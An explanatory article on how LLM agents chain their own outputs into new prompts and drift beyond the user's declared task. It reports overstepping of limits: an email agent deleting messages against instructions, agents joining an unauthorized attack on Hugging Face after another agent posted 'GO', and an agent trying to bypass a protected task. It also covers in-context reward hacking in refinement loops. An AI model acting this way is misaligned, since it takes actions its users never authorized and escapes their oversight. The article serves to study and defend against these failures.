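# Self-chaining of model outputs and the binding of prompts to a declared task in LLM agents

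## What are self-chaining and prompt-to-scope binding?

A large language model (LLM) takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text. An agent is an LLM run in a loop by software that engineers call the harness. The harness builds a prompt and sends it to the model, carries out any tool calls in the output (a tool might query a database, edit a file or send an email), and sends the results back in a new prompt. It also determines when the run stops.

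Self-chaining means feeding a model's output into a new prompt with no review in between. A person usually writes only the first prompt of a run, and much of the text in later prompts comes from the model itself, such as a plan, a note on what went wrong, or an instruction for another agent. Agents are useful largely because of self-chaining, since nobody has to write each prompt. But over a few rounds, the task can drift beyond what a person approved. Prompt-to-scope binding is meant to prevent this by tying every prompt in a run to what the original task authorises, so that text the model wrote along the way cannot widen the scope.

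Neither term has a standard definition. Researchers and engineers work on the same problems under the names prompt derivation (where the text of a prompt came from), authorization (what an agent may do, and on whose authority) and loop control (what ends a run).

### How an agent runs

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt by placing instructions for the model, tool definitions, a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands run) and the working directory before the user's message. It then queries the model. If the output requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model outputs a plain message for the user, with no tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds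 of calls.

Each new prompt normally starts with the whole of the previous one. OpenAI chose this design to save computation, but it also matters for control, because the model's output accumulates after the user's request. After a few hundred calls, the request is a small fraction of the text. Its exact wording may also be lost. A model can handle only so much text at once (its context window), so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote a summary, which the harness used as the new input. The current version puts part of the history into an encrypted item that the user can't read.

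*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude Code agent, gives a small example. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first outputs a command to run the tests, and three fail. It then asks to read two files. Its third output edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass, and the model writes a closing message. One sentence from a person has led to three rounds of tool calls, with the results returned to the model each time "without yielding control back to your code". A developer can watch the messages, intercept tool calls, or require approval for some of them, but the loop doesn't wait for anyone to read the next prompt. The message labels also don't show who wrote what, because tool results are sent as "user messages", the same type used for anything a person types mid-run.

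### Five prompts, one reader

A root prompt is the first prompt of a run, which a person wrote or approved. A derived prompt is any later prompt that a model wrote wholly or partly. Every prompt after the first in Anthropic's example is derived, because each contains earlier model output. Most derived prompts are as routine as these, but the ones to worry about contain a new statement by the model of what to do next.

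The declared task is the request that the user or operator states before the run. Its scope is the set of actions, data and tools that the task authorises. Users rarely spell out the scope, which causes much of the difficulty.

In a hypothetical example, a sales manager asks an agent to summarize the quarter's sales. The agent can query the company's databases, start other agents and send email.

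| Prompt | What is new in it | Who wrote the new part | Did a person see it before it ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Summarise last quarter's sales on one page." | The manager | Yes |
| 2 | A plan (total the sales by region, explain any large change) and the sales figures | The model; the figures come from the database | No |
| 3 | A note that sales in the north fell by a fifth and that the summary should explain why | The model | No |
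| 4 | An instruction to a second agent: read the northern customers' accounts and list those who stopped buying | The model | No |
| 5 | A list of twelve lost customers, with the advice to send each a discount offer | The second agent | No |

After prompt 5 the agent sends twelve emails, finishes the page and reports back. The manager saw one prompt of the five.

Prompt 2 is within scope. Prompt 3 is arguable, though most managers would want to know about a drop of that size. Prompt 4 opens customer accounts, which were not part of the manager's request. The emails are an out-of-scope action, meaning an action that the declared task did not authorise, whether or not it does harm (the discounts might even win some customers back). Each prompt follows sensibly from the one before it, so the drift shows up only in a comparison with prompt 1. The second agent could not have made that comparison,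 because it started fresh from prompt 4, which does not contain the manager's request.

Several safeguards could have stopped this run. Prompt 4 could have included the limits from prompt 1, which is known as policy inheritance. A review gate could have paused the run before the second agent started, until a person approved the next step. An enforcement point, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call, could have refused the emails regardless of the justification in prompt 5.

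Suppose instead that the harness had sent the finished page to a model for criticism, had it rewritten, and sent it back for more criticism. That cycle of output, judgement and revision is a refinement loop. It needs an effective bound, which is a limit that covers the whole repeated path and ends the loop whatever the model outputs. A cap of five rewrites would not be an effective bound if each round of criticism reset the count to zero.

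### When people read every step

Chaining originally involved a person between the model's steps. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) defined it as breaking a complex task into smaller steps, each an independent run of the model, where the output of one or more steps becomes input for the next. They borrowed the idea from crowdsourcing, where jobs were commonly split among many workers. Their main example turns blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly paragraph with advice. One step splits the feedback into separate problems, another proposes remedies for each, and a last one writes the paragraph. Between steps, the user could read the output, correct it or discard parts of it. The user could also rewrite a step's prompt or change how the steps were connected.

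Wu and colleagues tested this on 20 people at a large software company, none of them machine-learning specialists. Each person did one of two tasks, writing the feedback paragraph or making English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris, once with Chaining and once with a "Sandbox", a single text box with a run button. Both interfaces used the same model, Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, and the researchers balanced the order in which people used them. Two raters who did not know which interface had produced which result preferred the Chaining result 85% and 80% of the time.

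With Chaining, 77% of people's edits refined what the model had written, compared with 41% in the Sandbox, where they more often discarded the output and ran the model again.

In the Sandbox, five of the 20 participants strayed from their task, and the researchers had to remind them of it several times. One, who was meant to be making flashcards, saw the model's sentence "That man is suspicious to me" and began trying to get the model to tell a story. Wu and colleagues found that Chaining helped prevent such tangents because each step had a clear goal and people were careful with intermediate outputs, knowing that a mistake would carry through to later steps.

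This is thin evidence about agents. The five who wandered were people led on by an older model's output, and the study gives no matching count for Chaining. Chaining also gave people both narrow steps and a reason to read what passed between them, so the study can't separate their effects. That distinction became important a year later, when developers kept the narrow steps but no longer had a person read the intermediate outputs.

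### Taking the reader out

Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, released a program named Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI. Both programs connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to itself and ran chains of prompts in a continuous loop, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023).

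BabyAGI is the easier of the two to follow because an early version was only 140 lines long, including comments and blank lines. The user supplied an objective and a first task. According to the notes published with BabyAGI, the script then ran an "infinite loop" in which it took the first task on the list, had the model carry it out, stored the result, and had the model create new tasks based on that result. The prompt for carrying out a task, which LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reproduces, is a template with blanks for the objective, the tasks already completed and the current task. After the first round, only the objective came from the user, and the model's output filled the other two blanks.

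In AI Chains, by contrast, the researchers had laid out the steps beforehand, and the model supplied only the material passed between them, which a person then reviewed. In BabyAGI the model's output determined the steps, and nobody reviewed it. Every such prompt did include the objective, which might count as a primitive form of binding, but an objective such as growing a Twitter following, one of the uses Kahn mentions, rules out hardly anything.

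The practical danger was small at first because, Kahn reports, Nakajima's original version did not act on its responses. If its task list strayed from the goal, it only produced text and ran up an OpenAI bill. Other developers soon built versions that did act on the internet. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk, though he could easily imagine such systems becoming hard to control. Kahn also worried that a careless request might lead an agent to buy things or make appointments that the user never intended.

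The user guide for AutoGPT (formerly written Auto-GPT) describes an optional "continuous mode" that runs without user authorization, which implies that the ordinary mode required it. The developers advise against using continuous mode because the program may run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

### Loops that run for hours

Commercial coding agents can now run without a person between steps as a standard feature, with more controls on this than in 2023. In April 2026 OpenAI added a command to Codex, /goal, that keeps the agent working until it evaluates the goal as complete or uses up a token budget (a cap on the amount of text processed). Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, traced the feature mainly to two stored prompts that the harness injects at the end of a turn. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that after an ordinary prompt the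 agent works, reports and waits, while under a goal it works, checks and either continues or finishes. The user can pause or clear the goal at any time. If an automatic turn makes no tool call, the harness withholds the next automatic turn to keep the agent from looping without making progress.

Claude Code has a command of the same name, which works a little differently. After each turn a second, smaller model reads the conversation and returns a verdict on whether the user's condition holds, with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the reason becomes guidance for the next turn, as Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains. So one model's output steers another model's next step with no person in between, which is self-chaining as a product feature. A separate setting, auto mode, approves tool calls without asking the user. Anthropic sums up the pair neatly: "auto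 mode removes per-tool prompts, and `/goal` removes per-turn prompts". ("Prompts" here are requests for the person's input.)

Anthropic evidently expects some of these runs to be long. When background work holds up a goal, the harness has the agent check on that work after 30 minutes, then after another hour, then every two hours. According to the newsletter article *Codex Goal Mode Changes the Job From Prompting to Contract Writing*, OpenAI's changelog mentions runs of hours or days.

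The wording of the goal is the main thing that ties such a run to its declared task. In Codex, the goal text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. OpenAI also advises users to name the files, tools and data that the agent may use, and Anthropic suggests writing in constraints such as "no other test file is modified". This advice is sensible, but it leaves the scope as text that a model has to interpret. Claude Code's evaluator runs no tools and can assess only what appears in the conversation. It also judges only whether the stated condition is met, which is a narrower question than whether the run stayed within scope. Given the condition "a one-page summary of last quarter's sales exists", it could correctly return "met" for the sales run above, despite the twelve emails. Setting a goal does not change permission settings, so in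 Claude Code's manual mode the agent still asks before any tool call that the user's settings don't already allow.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sorts current loops by what the person hands over. In a turn-based loop, the person hands over checking the work. In a goal-based loop, they hand over deciding when to stop, and in a time-based loop, deciding when to start. In a "proactive" loop, they hand over the prompt as well. Anthropic's example is an instruction that runs every hour and tells agents to search a feedback channel for bug reports, triage and fix each one, and have another agent review the fixes, all in auto mode so that the agents don't stop to ask permission. A person wrote that instruction once, but what the agents try to fix each hour depends on what has arrived in the channel since the last run.

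## How can chained outputs escape human review?

The agents in the hourly bug-fixing loop write their own later prompts, which can go unread even if nobody hides them. Such a prompt can lead a run to do something no person approved in five ways, which often work together and don't require an attacker.

### Approval stays with the first prompt

Someone who approves an agent's task can't read every command beforehand, as they could with an ordinary script, because the commands don't exist yet. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the sequence of tool calls emerges during the run from whatever the model has in its context at the time, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. In the sales example, nobody could have shown the manager prompt 4 at the start, because it depended on a sales figure that the agent had not yet looked up.

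A derived prompt can also replace the user's request entirely. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had an orchestrator (an agent that splits up a task and hands out the parts) pass factual questions to executor agents that could search the web. One question was about the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The orchestrator assumed the title was a film and told the executor to find the year of "the most notable film or short film" with that name. The executor then searched for a film, although the user had approved a question about a book.

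A wrong release year is harmless, but the effect is measurable. On facts newer than the models' training data, a single agent with web search averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 66% when an orchestrator had to delegate. On older facts, both setups scored 77%. The same model served as orchestrator and executor, so a weaker executor can't explain the gap.

### The model loses track of who wrote what

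A model receives its context as one long text, in which the harness labels each part as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. These labels don't fully determine which source the model attributes each part to because, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), models also use the style and position of the text to infer who is speaking.

Position matters a good deal here. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed conflicting instructions inside realistic material: an operator's prompt of about 200 words, a user request, a file returned by a tool and a page of saved notes. The later instruction won more than half the time in 25 of the 26 model configurations tested. In an agent's run, plans, notes and tool results all come after the original request, so a preference for later text is a preference for derived text. (The experiment used outright conflicts,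 though, and a model's plan seldom contradicts the user so openly.)

Having the harness make the model treat every tool result as data is too simple a solution, because the user's request can turn a tool result into an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email asking when the next model will be released. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the agent only needs to summarize the question. But if the user has asked the agent to respond to new emails, the same text becomes an instruction to reply and to disclose project details that the operator has told the agent to keep inside the company, even though the user hasn't seen the email.

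### Each step reinterprets the last

In the sales example, a reviewer who saw any two neighbouring prompts might well have approved the second.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much content a chain of this kind can lose when nobody checks the intermediate results. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for reversible pairs of edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files. A perfect model would return the original ledger. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was half. A reviewer who checked only the early edits would have learned little about the later ones, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits but 48% and 64% after 20.

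The percentages measure damage to documents, so they don't carry over to agents that act outside a task's scope. Laban and colleagues also describe the errors as "sparse but severe", which complicates the idea of slow drift, because a chain may run without errors for several steps and then lose a lot at once.

Failures can also go unreported between steps. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' runs, the orchestrator told an executor to take growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated access. The executor didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

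### The user's limit drops out

Codex and other agents shorten conversations that grow too long, a process called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents do this by having a model write a summary. If the summary leaves out a limit that the user set, and the harness keeps no other copy in the context, the model has no record of that limit.

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent she had given access to her email, had begun deleting messages without her approval. She had asked it to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshot, in which she writes "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and tells the agent to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The agent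 kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and Yue had to run to the computer to end it.

Fortune (2026) reported the same day that she had used the workflow safely on a test inbox for weeks. She said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction.

Yue's compaction explanation is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis, and parts of the story remain unclear. She had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This seems to contradict her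 explanation, but her question mentioned the rule, so the answer is poor evidence of what the model had in its context during the deletions. Compaction also does not explain why the agent carried on after three messages telling it not to.

A later experiment makes her explanation more credible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". They let the context grow past 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compacted it into a summary, and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with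 28 of the 75 (37%) where the rule was missing.

In one session that Wang and colleagues show in full, the summary also changed the task. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then carried out that job. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so a lost rule is only part of the problem.

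How often limits disappear depends heavily on the setting. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations, and the compactors they tested kept only 17% of them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* and found that 81% of the users' constraints survived. The first study mostly used smaller open-weight models and often stitched unrelated conversations together, so the second is probably closer to what users of commercial coding agents experience. Even in the second study, though, summaries lost 36.8% of the statements about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of the statements about what to build.

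Salle and colleagues suggest that prohibitions can get lost when a model compacts its conversation into a summary, because it keeps what it needs to continue and can continue without them. An agent can also reread its files to see what it has built, but a rule against touching something may exist only in the conversation. The loss grows over a long run because each summary draws on the previous one. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. For the two newest models whose runs compacted often enough to judge, compacting more often barely changed the task scores, so someone who checked only the scores would not have noticed that rules were missing.

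*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that compaction deletes from rules that remain in a long conversation but get less of the model's attention. The two problems need different remedies. A harness can fix deletion by keeping the original text, as the training setup in *RECAP* (2026) does when it places the model's summary after the unchanged task prompt. But it adds that summary as a new user message, which again makes it unclear whether the user or the model wrote it.

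### Another agent takes the output as its instruction

When one agent delegates to another, the recipient normally sees only the instruction. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) formalizes this setup. The first agent may forward the task unchanged, omit or rephrase parts of it, or not forward it. The second agent cannot see the original task or the first agent's reasoning. The second agent in the sales example could not see them either.

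A much larger case occurred in July 2026, during internal security tests at OpenAI. The company had given tens of thousands of agents separate hacking exercises and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a shared place where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though this was not part of their exercises. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which was carried out at OpenAI's offices by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

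On the message board, one agent's output regularly became another's task. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found that 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. People had chosen only the exercise that each run began with, not these assignments.

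OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure and that the user had asked for something else. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" in its reasoning and went ahead. It had been waiting for approval, and it treated the other agent's message as that approval.

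Unlike the second agent in the sales example, these agents still had their original tasks to compare the assignments with. METR found that some agents recognized the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. Others read the same board and declined. Passing the original task along with every instruction is useful, but it would not have been enough here. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four contributing patterns, along with cheating on the exercises, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorized communication. The agents ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen to a customer.

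METR's evidence has limits too. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, which they analysed largely with AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also redact non-public information.

People could have read the messages. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not learn of its significance. OpenAI's automated monitors of agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

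### What a 1% risk per step adds up to

A simple calculation shows why the number of unread steps matters. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of leaving the task's scope, whatever happened in the steps before. A run of 50 steps stays within scope throughout with probability 0.99^50, or 60.5%. The chance of at least one departure is therefore

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%.

Suppose a perfect reviewer now checks the run after every tenth step, spots any departure and puts the run back on task. Each stretch of ten steps has a 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6% chance of a departure, and the chance of at least one over five stretches is still 39.5%. The reviews shorten departures without making them rarer. At worst, the agent leaves scope on the first step of a stretch and builds nine further steps on that departure before the reviewer sees it, compared with 49 in the unreviewed run. If the agent never corrects itself,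 the average number of steps built on an unseen departure falls from 10.5 per run to 2.2. That is a large improvement unless one of the remaining steps does serious damage, such as deleting every email in an inbox.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to ordinary mistakes and also use it to calculate how many steps it takes for a given share of runs to go wrong. With a 1% risk per step, half of all runs have gone wrong by step 69. With a 0.1% risk, that point comes at step 693, so a small gain in reliability allows a much longer run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the formula to chains of delegating agents. If each handover loses 3% of what the user intended, five agents lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. That 3% is an assumption, as is the 1% here. Researchers have measured how often whole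 runs overstep (19.2% in one benchmark that SmarterArticles describes), but a rate per run can't directly replace a rate per step.

The assumption that steps are independent is harder to defend. Each prompt contains the output of earlier steps, so a mistake in one step becomes part of the input to the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running sum and planting wrong answers in the history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history was entirely correct, which they attributed to its length. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, and led to new errors with a similar structure. Models also miss explicit constraints more often as contexts grow, according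 to *LOCA-bench* (2026).

If the risk per step rises during a run, the simple formula underestimates the chance of at least one departure. With a 1% risk at each of the first 25 steps and 3% at each of the remaining 25, perhaps because a compaction dropped a rule halfway, that chance is about 64%.

Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. Sinha and colleagues found that models which reason before answering were largely unaffected by their earlier mistakes, and agents sometimes notice an error and correct it. Departures may also cluster in a few bad runs. If nine runs in ten carry no risk and the tenth carries a 10% risk per step, the average is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of runs ever leave scope, and those tend to do so repeatedly. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the damage slowed over time. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of a document's content through the first pair of edits.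 At that rate it would have kept 56% after ten pairs, but it kept 71.5%.

So 39.5% is not a forecast for any real agent. Most of the experiments above also measured wrong answers rather than actions outside a task's scope, and a model that makes more arithmetic errors after making one may not overstep more after overstepping once. The calculation still shows that a risk too small to notice in one step can matter over a long run, and that frequent review limits how far an agent strays from its task.

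### Approving operations is not approving outcomes

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a person could approve every tool call without having approved the result. People state what they want as a task but grant permission for single operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A record might contain "forty-seven green lights" without showing what the approved operations led to.

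Huang's examples offer limited support for the idea that a person can approve each operation and still be surprised by the combined result, because approval in these cases was missing or had no effect. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 executives' records despite limits that the user had written in capital letters. In another, Amazon's coding tool decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The third is the case of Yue's inbox. In each case, the damage came from drastic operations that, according to Huang, nobody had authorized. Asking a person about that one command might well have prevented the damage.

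The argument still holds, and the sales example illustrates it better. Suppose the harness had asked the manager to approve each call beforehand. Reading the northern accounts is normal, and so is offering one lost customer a discount. The manager could reasonably have agreed to each request and, after twelve emails, found that the company had a discount campaign nobody had decided on. Approving each step doesn't amount to approving the whole, because the cost or risk may come from the combination.

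Huang favours having people approve the desired end state first. He draws on a Google DeepMind proposal that people should delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified automatically. That rule would exclude much useful work, since no formal test can establish that a page is a good summary of the quarter's sales. Checking only the requested outcome would also miss the emails, because the page was fine.

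A practical objection to both kinds of review is that most chains are harmless, and people use agents so that they don't have to read every step. When Claude Code reruns a failing test and edits the file responsible, having someone approve the second prompt adds little. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, 17 of the 19 models completed all 20 edits of Python code with essentially no loss. Even after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that communication between agents "is not problematic behavior on its own". A person who has to approve hundreds of calls in a single turn will also probably stop reading the requests.

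This is a good reason not to review everything, but a weaker one for reviewing nothing, because a good record doesn't reveal which chain will go wrong (Yue's agent had behaved for weeks). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* weighs the expected harm of an action against the burden of reviewing it. If a step has a 1% chance of leaving scope and takes a minute to review, the review is worthwhile only when a departure would take more than 100 minutes to put right. Reading a test file will hardly ever meet that standard, but permanently deleting someone's email easily could.

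## What goes wrong when a model keeps refining its own output?

Developers often use a refinement loop so that a model checks the work instead of a person. The judge that criticizes or scores each draft is often the same model as the writer, with different instructions. These loops can improve the work a great deal, but they can also raise the judge's score while the work gets worse. When the writer is an agent with tools, the feedback can also lead it to take actions that nobody authorized.

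### Draft, critique, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model for every role. The model answers the user's request. The harness sends the request and the answer back with an instruction to give specific feedback, then sends everything back again with an instruction to revise. Each revision prompt also contains all the earlier drafts and the feedback on them. If x is the request, y₀ and y₁ are the first two drafts, and f₀ and f₁ are the feedback on each, the model writes its third draft from

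x, y₀, f₀, y₁, f₁.

A person supplies only the fixed instructions and the input x. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback includes a stop signal.

In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model then noted that this was slow and that a formula would give the same result, and it revised the program to use the formula. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, refined outputs beat first drafts by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from the early revisions. On a task that involved fitting up to 30 given concepts into a sentence, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one revision, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

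The loop barely improved maths scores. The models could often fix a mistake, but they couldn't tell that they had made one. GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT said that everything looked good for 94% of the answers. The gain was more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to agents that try a task several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the harness adds it to the prompt for the next attempt, usually keeping the last one to three notes. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game over 12 attempts. It also solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where the previous best was GPT-4's 80%.

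The model wrote the notes, but much of the information behind them came from outside the model. On trivia questions, the harness compared each answer with the correct one, which a real user wouldn't have. In the game, the environment reported when a task was complete, and in the best runs a fixed rule flagged attempts that repeated the same action or took more than 30 actions. For the programming problems, the model wrote its own tests, but the results came from executing them.

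### How the score and the work come apart

A judge's score is an imperfect measure of what the user wants, and its errors cause problems when they favour some drafts over others. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge that is too generous by the same amount on every draft still ranks the drafts correctly.

Suppose the harness in the sales example sends the manager's page to a judge, which marks it down for not explaining why northern sales fell. The writer has no data on the cause, but it adds a sentence blaming a competitor's price cut, and the score rises from 7 to 8. The loop keeps the change, although the invented fact has made the page worse. A loop that keeps whatever scores well will tend to accumulate the judge's mistakes, even if neither model planned it.

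Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking usually means that a model learns during training to score highly without doing what its developers wanted. Here the process happens entirely in the prompts, and the model's weights don't change.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model judged each essay, giving written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it. The researchers ran this for five rounds, once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4. They also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays using the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody saw more than one version of it.

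When GPT-3.5 was the judge, its scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, people saw the essays stop improving after the first rewrite or get worse. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues had another copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The conversation, rather than a general leniency in the model, therefore seems to have inflated the judge's scores. In further runs with GPT-3.5, the researchers varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see. The inflation was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one.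 When the numbers differed, the inflation was no longer statistically significant, even though one of the two copies then saw more text.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and judge share the same misconceptions about good writing because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the copy that agreed with the human raters was the same model too. With only 23 essays, the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that separating the contexts removes the problem. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found the same general pattern beyond essays, with six models increasingly favouring their own output during self-refinement across many languages and tasks. Refinement made the text more fluent but did not necessarily improve what the prompt had asked the model to improve.

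### From louder tweets to protected tasks

The other early paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt, is about side effects. The agent gets better at its stated goal but causes harm that the goal didn't mention. This differs from the essay experiment, where the score and the human ratings diverged on the same goal.

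The paper describes two routes. In output refinement, the model keeps rewriting a text. When GPT-4 revised tweets to get more engagement, they became more toxic. In policy refinement, the agent changes its plan of action in response to what happens. According to Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, a GPT-3.5 agent in this part of the study tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. The sales agent also followed this second route when a note that the summary should explain the fall in sales led it to access customer accounts.

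Wan and colleagues repeated both experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-405B. Toxicity tended to rise from one version to the next in 55% of tweet-writing runs for GPT-3.5, 69% for Qwen, 76% for GPT-4 and 85% for Llama. Random changes would produce a share of about half, so the GPT-3.5 figure is weak evidence on its own, but the average trend was significantly upward for all four models. They also had four copies of GPT-4 compete for ten rounds, with all four starting each new round from the most engaging tweet of the previous one. Toxicity tended to rise in 69% of those runs.

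For policy refinement, the agents worked with simulated tools, and GPT-4 judged whether they had behaved unsafely. It found that they had in 22% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers then varied how many tool errors a run could contain:

| Maximum errors in a run | Unsafe runs, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe runs, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 32% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 6% |

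GPT-3.5 was much more likely to act unsafely when it could run into two errors. Wan and colleagues suspect that with three, it often gave up before doing anything unsafe. GPT-4 showed no such rise. They attribute this to its tendency to stop when it couldn't finish safely. Judging from the percentages, each setting probably had about 50 runs, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

In one of the runs that Wan and colleagues print in full, the user asked an agent to delete every task with "Test" in the title from a to-do list. The second of three matching tasks was protected, and the tool returned an error. The agent reasoned that the protection had caused the failure and tried to get around it by changing the task's status, although nothing in the request authorized it to remove a safeguard. The tool refused the status change too, so no harm followed, but only because the block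 was in the tool and not in the prompt.

GPT-4's restraint in this one small test doesn't establish how today's agents respond to obstacles. OpenAI listed persistence at seemingly impossible tasks among the patterns behind the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Studies of out-of-scope actions in general provide broader evidence.

### Newer models

More capable models seem less prone to the crude score inflation seen in 2024, but they still follow bad feedback, sometimes even when doing so changes the task. Much of the evidence comes from programming and maths, where researchers can check results without human raters.

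In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 184 programming problems. On each turn, the model wrote a program, and the harness showed it one test the program had failed. For each problem, the researchers had swapped the expected outputs of two tests, making both wrong. The setup is harsh because a correct program fails only the wrong tests, so all the feedback the model gets on it is misleading.

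All six models got worse over the turns. Claude improved steadily when the tests were correct but kept declining when two were wrong. GPT-5 often recovered when a later turn showed it a correct test. It made such errors on 30 of the problems, compared with 57 for Claude.

In most of the models, the most common error was what Chen and colleagues call semantic drifting, in which the model concludes that it must have misunderstood the problem and rewrites its program to solve a different one. The models seldom cheated blatantly, for example by writing a program that recognizes a test's input and returns the expected output. Semantic drifting is more worrying for a declared task than an inflated score, because one wrong test result can lead the model to replace the user's specification with its own new reading of it.

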